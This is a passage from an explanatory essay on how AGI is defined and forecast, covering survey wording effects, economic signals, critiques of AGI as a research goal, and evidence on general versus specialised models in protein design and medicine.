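| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and sound, against judges who try to expose it |
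| Knowledge and reasoning | Get 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to; do as well as the 75th percentile of students on a school mathematics exam | Get at least 75% on every subject in MMLU and 90% on average |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
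| Physical skill | None | Assemble a detailed model car from its instructions |

People wrote these conditions when all of them looked difficult, and progress since then has been very uneven. The best models passed 90 percent on MMLU some time ago. Meeting the video game's 100-hour limit would have been an impressive sign of efficient learning for a program that started from nothing, but a language model may have read a walkthrough of every room. The model car condition could keep the harder question open for years, even if AI systems took over most office work, because it requires a robot with skilful hands.

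A Metaculus forecast of the date of "general AI" is partly a forecast about robotics, because one of the conditions involves a robot. That condition matters more to someone planning a car factory, while the others matter more to someone worried about office jobs, so neither can learn what they want to know from a single date.

Forecasts about the Marcus–Brundage bet show how much depends on the number of successes required. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus, the sceptic, an 83 percent chance of winning. Yet related forecasts gave a 99 percent chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90 percent chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs into a checkable form. The later deadline in the related forecasts explains some of the difference. The rest comes from the bet's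 requirement of eight successes, at least two of them at the level of the best people in the world.

People who bet on AGI can also choose definitions that suit them. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs. His prediction failed. But an AI system that can formalise a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem would probably pass his test, and few people would call it AGI on that basis alone.

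### The same progress, twenty years apart

Two honest forecasts can differ widely, as a simple example shows. Suppose there are very many work tasks, and every occupation consists of 20 of them, chosen at random. Suppose also that AI can do half of the tasks today and that the share it can't do halves every two years, so it can do 75 percent in two years and 87.5 percent in four.

AI can take over a whole occupation only if it can do all 20 of its tasks. When it can do 90 percent of all tasks, it can do every task in only 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, of occupations. To cover half the occupations, it has to do 96.6 percent of tasks. Four definitions of AGI then give these dates:

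| AGI means that AI can do | Share of all tasks required | Years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all tasks | 50% | 0 |
| 90 percent of all tasks | 90% | 4.6 |
| Every task in half of all occupations | 96.6% | 7.8 |
| Every task in 99 percent of occupations | 99.95% | 19.9 |

Two forecasters could agree on every detail of AI's progress, yet one could say that AGI is already here and the other that it is twenty years away. More evidence about AI wouldn't narrow their disagreement, which is about what "AGI" means.

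Real occupations aren't random collections of tasks, and tasks that are hard for AI tend to occur together. Plumbers and nurses have many such tasks and translators have few. This clustering brings the later dates forward. In the most extreme case, where AI can do either all or none of the tasks in any occupation, it would cover 99 percent of occupations after 11.3 years, which is still more than a decade after it covered half of them.

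Forecasts can also differ when the definitions ought to agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On a separate question about doing every occupation better and more cheaply, the combined forecast gave an even chance only by 2116.

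An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Researchers' forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than their date for every task, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps they thought of test problems when asked about tasks, and of surgeons and priests when asked about occupations. The difference in wording moved the forecast by more than most disagreements about the technology do.

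The answers were also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. One year of progress, including the release of ChatGPT, brought those forecasts forward by 13 and 48 years. The dates from both surveys are a poor guide to what researchers believe in late 2026. The effect of the wording is the more lasting finding, because newer models would not prevent it.

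Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", which it describes as more skilled than the most capable people and able to work alone for days or weeks at a time. Many readers treat this as a prediction of AGI, although it sets a far higher standard than most definitions of AGI do. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* adds that it isn't entirely clear how wide a range of capabilities the term covers.

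### Forecasting without the word

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by asking about AI's effects. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, helped run a newer survey of groups ranging from the general public to AI researchers. Roytburg reports that most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. That is a large effect for one technology, but far less than the growth of 5 or 10 percent that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about.

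Halperin also looks for a forecast in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates should rise. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates, so if investors expected AI to raise growth by five points, real rates should be about five points higher.

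Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021. Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres, and he told Roytburg that Astra had added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. He takes this as a hint that the models disappointed investors. It could also mean that the models frightened some investors into buying safe bonds, which pushes yields down. Either way, interest rates at best measure the growth investors expect from AI, and a narrow system that was brilliant at science could produce as much growth as a general one.

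Todd would rather people forecast particular abilities, such as automating AI research or doing most remote work for no more than a skilled person costs. AI Futures, a forecasting group, has defined a series of such milestones, beginning with an "Automated Coder" that could replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI project. These milestones are clearer than AGI because each describes a job that people already do, and each matters for a specific reason. For example, a system that automated AI research could speed up all later progress, whether or not it could follow the plot of a film.

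Milestones such as the automation of AI research are vague too. In early 2026 Todd put the chance of AI automating AI research before 2029 at about 25 percent, but it is unclear whether the milestone would be met if AI wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code while people still decided which experiments were worth running. He suggests making the milestone more precise by asking whether progress would slow more if the laboratory stopped using AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers.

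## Whether AGI is a good goal for research

A research goal should help people choose between projects, see whether they are making progress, and know when to stop. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had a goal like this. Health workers vaccinated people around each outbreak, counted the remaining cases, and stopped once there were none.

The goal of AGI used to help researchers somewhat in choosing projects. In 2006 a researcher who wanted AGI had a reason to work on a program that could learn many games instead of a stronger chess program. The goal is less helpful now because so many projects would make a model more general in some way. Better memory, better vision, fewer careless mistakes and skilful robot hands would all do this, and generality alone gives researchers no way to rank them.

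A definition of AGI can provide a way to measure progress, but different definitions lead to different measures. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who proposed the Employment Test in 2005, wanted to measure progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). A robot that cleaned hotel rooms would be considerable progress by Nilsson's measure, but hardly any by Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100, which leaves out motor skills.

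As a research goal, AGI is least useful for deciding when to stop. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face (and not the Mitchell who wrote *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*), told Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that companies would soon declare AGI achieved because so much money had gone into it. Eighteen months later, Brockman and Huang more or less did so. OpenAI carried on and released another model by November. Mondaq's *Special Edition* quotes Brockman as calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and a company can't plan to stop at AGI if it can't tell when it has got there. Even a clear threshold might not have stopped OpenAI, since its competitors would have kept going.

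### Six traps

The position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) goes further, arguing that AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals at all. It describes six traps and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse.

One problem with AGI as a research goal is the "illusion of consensus", in which a shared word makes people think they agree. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told Donald Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon". One listener could have imagined a robot workforce and another a better chatbot, without either noticing the difference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disputed terms as such. Researchers who study fairness in AI know that it has incompatible mathematical definitions, so they can say which one they mean.

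Vague goals can also lead to poor experiments, because almost any result seems to support them. The paper's example is a 2022 study that treated a model's ability to connect objects with a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether this was the same as human imagination. Another common fault is to try many things, notice one that worked, and present it as the original hypothesis.

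"Presuming value-neutrality" means presenting a decision about what matters as purely technical. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as an example. Its formula looks neutral, but it weights a simple coin game far more heavily than running a hospital ward. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, openly puts economic value first.

In a "goal lottery", researchers take up a goal because of luck, fashion or money, without a good scientific or social reason for it. Many try to get the top score on a popular benchmark because it brings attention and funding, even if the benchmark is a poor guide to how a model will perform in use. Luck can matter as much as money. Neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, came back into favour in the 2010s partly because chips that happened to suit them were widely available.

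Calling a system general lets developers put off deciding what it is for and what "general" means. The paper calls this "generality debt", by analogy with "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that cause more work later. It lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and whether it can handle data unlike its training data. Mitchell told Hendrix that developers train models on newspapers, blog posts, fan fiction about the pop group NSYNC and pictures of cats, then call the mixture general without examining what is in it. This makes it hard for them to predict what the model will do well.

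The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving people out of the choice of goals. If a general system can supposedly do medicine, its developers may see no need to ask doctors or patients what it should do. Cost also excludes people, because even the best research universities have only a fraction of the computing power of large companies. The companies therefore have more say over what the field works on.

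The false agreement and the postponed decisions follow directly from the word's vagueness. The case that AGI makes experiments worse is weaker. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that every problem in that part of the paper also exists without AGI, and the paper doesn't measure whether studies that mention AGI are worse than others. Some studies that mention it, such as ARC Prize's, are careful. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are still somewhat sceptical of the ARC puzzles, because the publicity around them encourages people to chase scores.

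They make three recommendations:

- State scientific, engineering and social goals in specific terms.
- Pursue many goals by many methods, for example by dividing computing power more evenly among them.
- Give more academic disciplines, and more of the people whom AI affects, a say in choosing the goals.

Researchers could instead keep AGI as a goal and define it better, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule this out. They reply that many people like AGI because it offers one vision for the whole field, which is what they want to avoid, and that the word has too much hype attached to it. The point about hype is a good one, because a laboratory that publishes a careful definition still can't control what investors and politicians imagine when they hear the word.

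They also say that if the field wants a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is vaguer than AGI. Someone building a tutoring program and someone building a missile defence system could both adopt it, so it would not help a funder choose between them.

### Investors and accountability

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the term's vagueness benefits the people who use it. In their view, promises of AGI help companies raise billions from investors and governments while avoiding responsibility for present problems. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change.

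A goal isn't bad just because someone profits from it. Cancer researchers also raise money by promising cures. But a donor can find out whether a cancer drug works, while a company can announce AGI under whichever definition its newest model meets. Hanna and Bender's criticism is strong on this point, but they are less convincing when they describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, since systems built on word prediction have now solved famous problems in mathematics.

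A precise definition doesn't guarantee accountability to the public either. The most precise one that Hanna and Bender mention is the $100 billion test in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. Huang prefers a similar standard. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* reports that he told investors milestones like AGI were "kind of senseless at this point" and that the question was whether AI did useful work and generated "profitable tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text that models process). The article includes the criticism that scams are also profitable.

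*Pathways to AGI* (2026) also calls companies' definitions political instruments. It suggests treating AGI as a disputed area of research instead of a milestone that a company can claim to have reached first. "AGI" would then name a field, as "medicine" does, and it would make no sense to ask when it will be achieved.

### Speed of learning as the goal

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, LeCun and two colleagues, keeps the idea of one main goal but replaces AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. The four researchers say a goal must be possible in theory, consistent with its name, and measurable. They think every well-known definition of AGI fails at least one of these tests, often because the definition treats human abilities as general when people are specialists.

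Their replacement, superhuman adaptable intelligence, is a system that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It doesn't have to be good at everything at once, so one copy could learn surgery and another tax law. They measure it by how fast it learns rather than by a checklist of skills, because the list of possible skills never ends.

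The measure is practical because testers can keep inventing new tasks and timing how long a system takes to learn them, much as ARC Prize did with its games. But they have to decide what counts as speed, since a system might need few examples but a lot of computing, or the reverse. A rich company could also make its system learn faster just by buying more chips.

Testers also have to decide how much each task counts. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in 2 days and hospital administration in 60, while another takes 20 days for each. If the two jobs count equally, the first system averages 31 days and the second 20, so the second is more adaptable. If bookkeeping counts nine times as much as hospital administration, the first system's average drops to 7.8 days and it becomes the more adaptable one.

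Goldfeder and his co-authors don't supply these weights. The paper's abstract refers to "anything important" people can do, while the formal definition covers any task people can do, which would include unimportant ones such as yodelling. For tasks beyond human ability, the researchers require "utility" but say they haven't yet defined it precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, and say the choice makes little difference to their argument.

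How importance is judged makes a large difference to the measure. By economic value, learning to place advertisements might count for more than learning an endangered language, and a public vote might reverse the order. "Important" is therefore no clearer than "general", but it has the advantage of making people ask who a task is important to. It also excludes useless tasks, such as memorising lists with no pattern, that have caused problems for definitions of generality.

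### Broad and specialised training

Goldfeder and his co-authors also expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. Their main example of a successful specialised system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes that proteins fold into.

In November 2026 OpenAI came close to testing the slogan, though without the laundry. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its general models did as well as specialised ones, or better, on most of its computational tests. These are some of the results, from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*, a Chinese news report:

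| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a given fragment | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predict how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predict a protein's complete shape (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

The general model was far behind at protein folding, so the slogan holds for that task. But the argument behind it, that a system with many tasks will lose to a specialist at each of them, fails for the other two. In laboratory tests, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) notes that a specialised model proposed their amino acid sequences. OpenAI's head of life sciences research, Joy Jiao, said that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News'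 *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*.

Results in medicine are also mixed. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* describes a study in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed two specialised tools for doctors on several medical benchmarks. Both tools are based on language models, so the study didn't compare broad training with narrow training from scratch. Spichak, a correspondent for a medical publisher, reports that the study is contested and that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of system helps patients.

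The best argument for specialising is that it costs less. Google's MedGemma is a family of fairly small models with extra medical training. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma models beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images, and that the smallest cost 500 times less to run than the most expensive model in the comparison. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a larger MedGemma model answered 84.7 percent of 3,076 medical questions correctly, outscoring two bigger general models.

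However, MedGemma started as a general model. General models can also catch up with a little extra training. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that medical models were slightly better at diagnosis from images, but the difference was not statistically significant. After brief training on the task, general models beat the best medical model on most of the image sets. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, predicts that the benefit of training a model on one field from the start will keep shrinking. A recent general model was trained on about 600 times as much text as its predecessor, which already includes a lot about wars.

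The most reliable method at present seems to be to train a model broadly and then specialise it. This doesn't make generality the right goal, since a hospital that only wants to read X-rays can also start with a broadly trained model. But OpenAI and DeepMind, which did much to develop broad training, were aiming at AGI at the time, and a funder who had insisted on one specific use might have turned them down. This is good evidence that a loosely defined goal can guide research while the goal is still distant.

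### AGI as a package of work

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning materials. They dropped the idea when they found a better explanation. She thinks researchers should likewise drop general intelligence and study particular capabilities.

A blog post, 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, agrees that AGI makes little sense as a scientific goal but defends it as a product, comparing it to the word processor. No single scientific principle unites correcting spelling, moving paragraphs and printing letters, yet everyone knows what a word processor is. It took over enough of a 1960s secretary's work to change the job completely, though not all of it. Similarly, AGI would be a machine that did enough intellectual tasks well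 enough that people used it instead of hiring someone.

Building one product with several abilities is a coherent goal, whether or not those abilities have a common cause such as g. Customers can want the abilities together because many jobs require reading, planning and remembering at the same time.

Defining AGI by whether it can replace workers doesn't give a fixed threshold, because replacing a worker depends on wages as well as on the machine. If an AI system costs $20 an hour, an employer might use it instead of a person who earns $60 but not instead of one who earns $15. The same system could then be AGI in a rich country and not in a poor one, and it could become AGI just because electricity got cheaper. This is a bigger problem for a laboratory than for an economist, because the laboratory could reach its goal without discovering anything.

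The word processor comparison shows that replacing most human work is a coherent goal, but it doesn't show that anyone should want it.

### Whether to fund work on memory

A concrete decision shows how much the choice of goal matters. Suppose a public funder has $10 million and receives a proposal to make language models learn from use and remember what they learned for months. The funder's goal affects when to pay for the work and when to stop:

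| Goal | Fund the work if | Measure progress by | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Poor memory keeps models below the chosen definition | Whatever the definition measures | A model meets the definition |
| Adaptability | Better memory would speed up learning | Time taken to learn new tasks | There is no obvious point |
| A profile of separate abilities | Memory is a serious weakness | Scores on memory tests | A model gets full marks for memory |
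| Helping people who can't speak | Their devices forget things they need | How well people manage with the device | The device meets their needs |

If the goal is AGI, the decision to fund work on long-term memory depends on how AGI is defined. If it is defined by the score out of 100, the case for funding was strong in 2025, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories and had more to gain there than in any other area. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, memory matters if forgetting keeps AI out of jobs. It probably does, since few employers would keep an assistant who forgot every client overnight. Someone who agrees with Huang that AGI has already arrived has no reason to fund the work as a way to reach it. Committee members who all support AGI could therefore take three different positions on the funding without realising that they disagree about the goal.

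A funder who wanted adaptability could teach a model one accounting program and test whether it learned another faster a month later. Remembering a customer's birthday would count only if it helped the model learn. Goldfeder and his co-authors favour research on world models, which let a system predict the effects of its actions, so they might prefer to spend the money on that.

A profile of separate abilities identifies the weakness most directly, and people can use it without agreeing on what AGI is. But a low score doesn't show that fixing the weakness is worth $10 million. GPT-5 also scored poorly on speed and on understanding images, so the funder would still need a reason to put memory first. The funder would also need scores for current models.

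The last row follows a suggestion by Mitchell, who once worked for a company that made assistive technology. She told Hendrix that policymakers should ask what a technology should be useful for, and what would have to be demonstrated to show that it was. A person who can't speak might need a device that remembers relatives' names and favourite phrases. A text file that the device reads every morning might be enough, and would cost far less than $10 million. The person might also want the device to forget private conversations, a need that a memory test wouldn't reveal.

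Research is therefore easiest to guide by naming a need, but funders who consider only one need at a time can miss research that would help with many. Suppose better AI memory would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $1 million to each of thirty groups, including teachers, nurses and people who can't speak. No group would pay for it alone, although together they would gain $30 million. Some funder has to be responsible for abilities that many groups need. It could set the goal as "memory that lasts for months", which is broad enough to help all thirty groups and specific enough to test.
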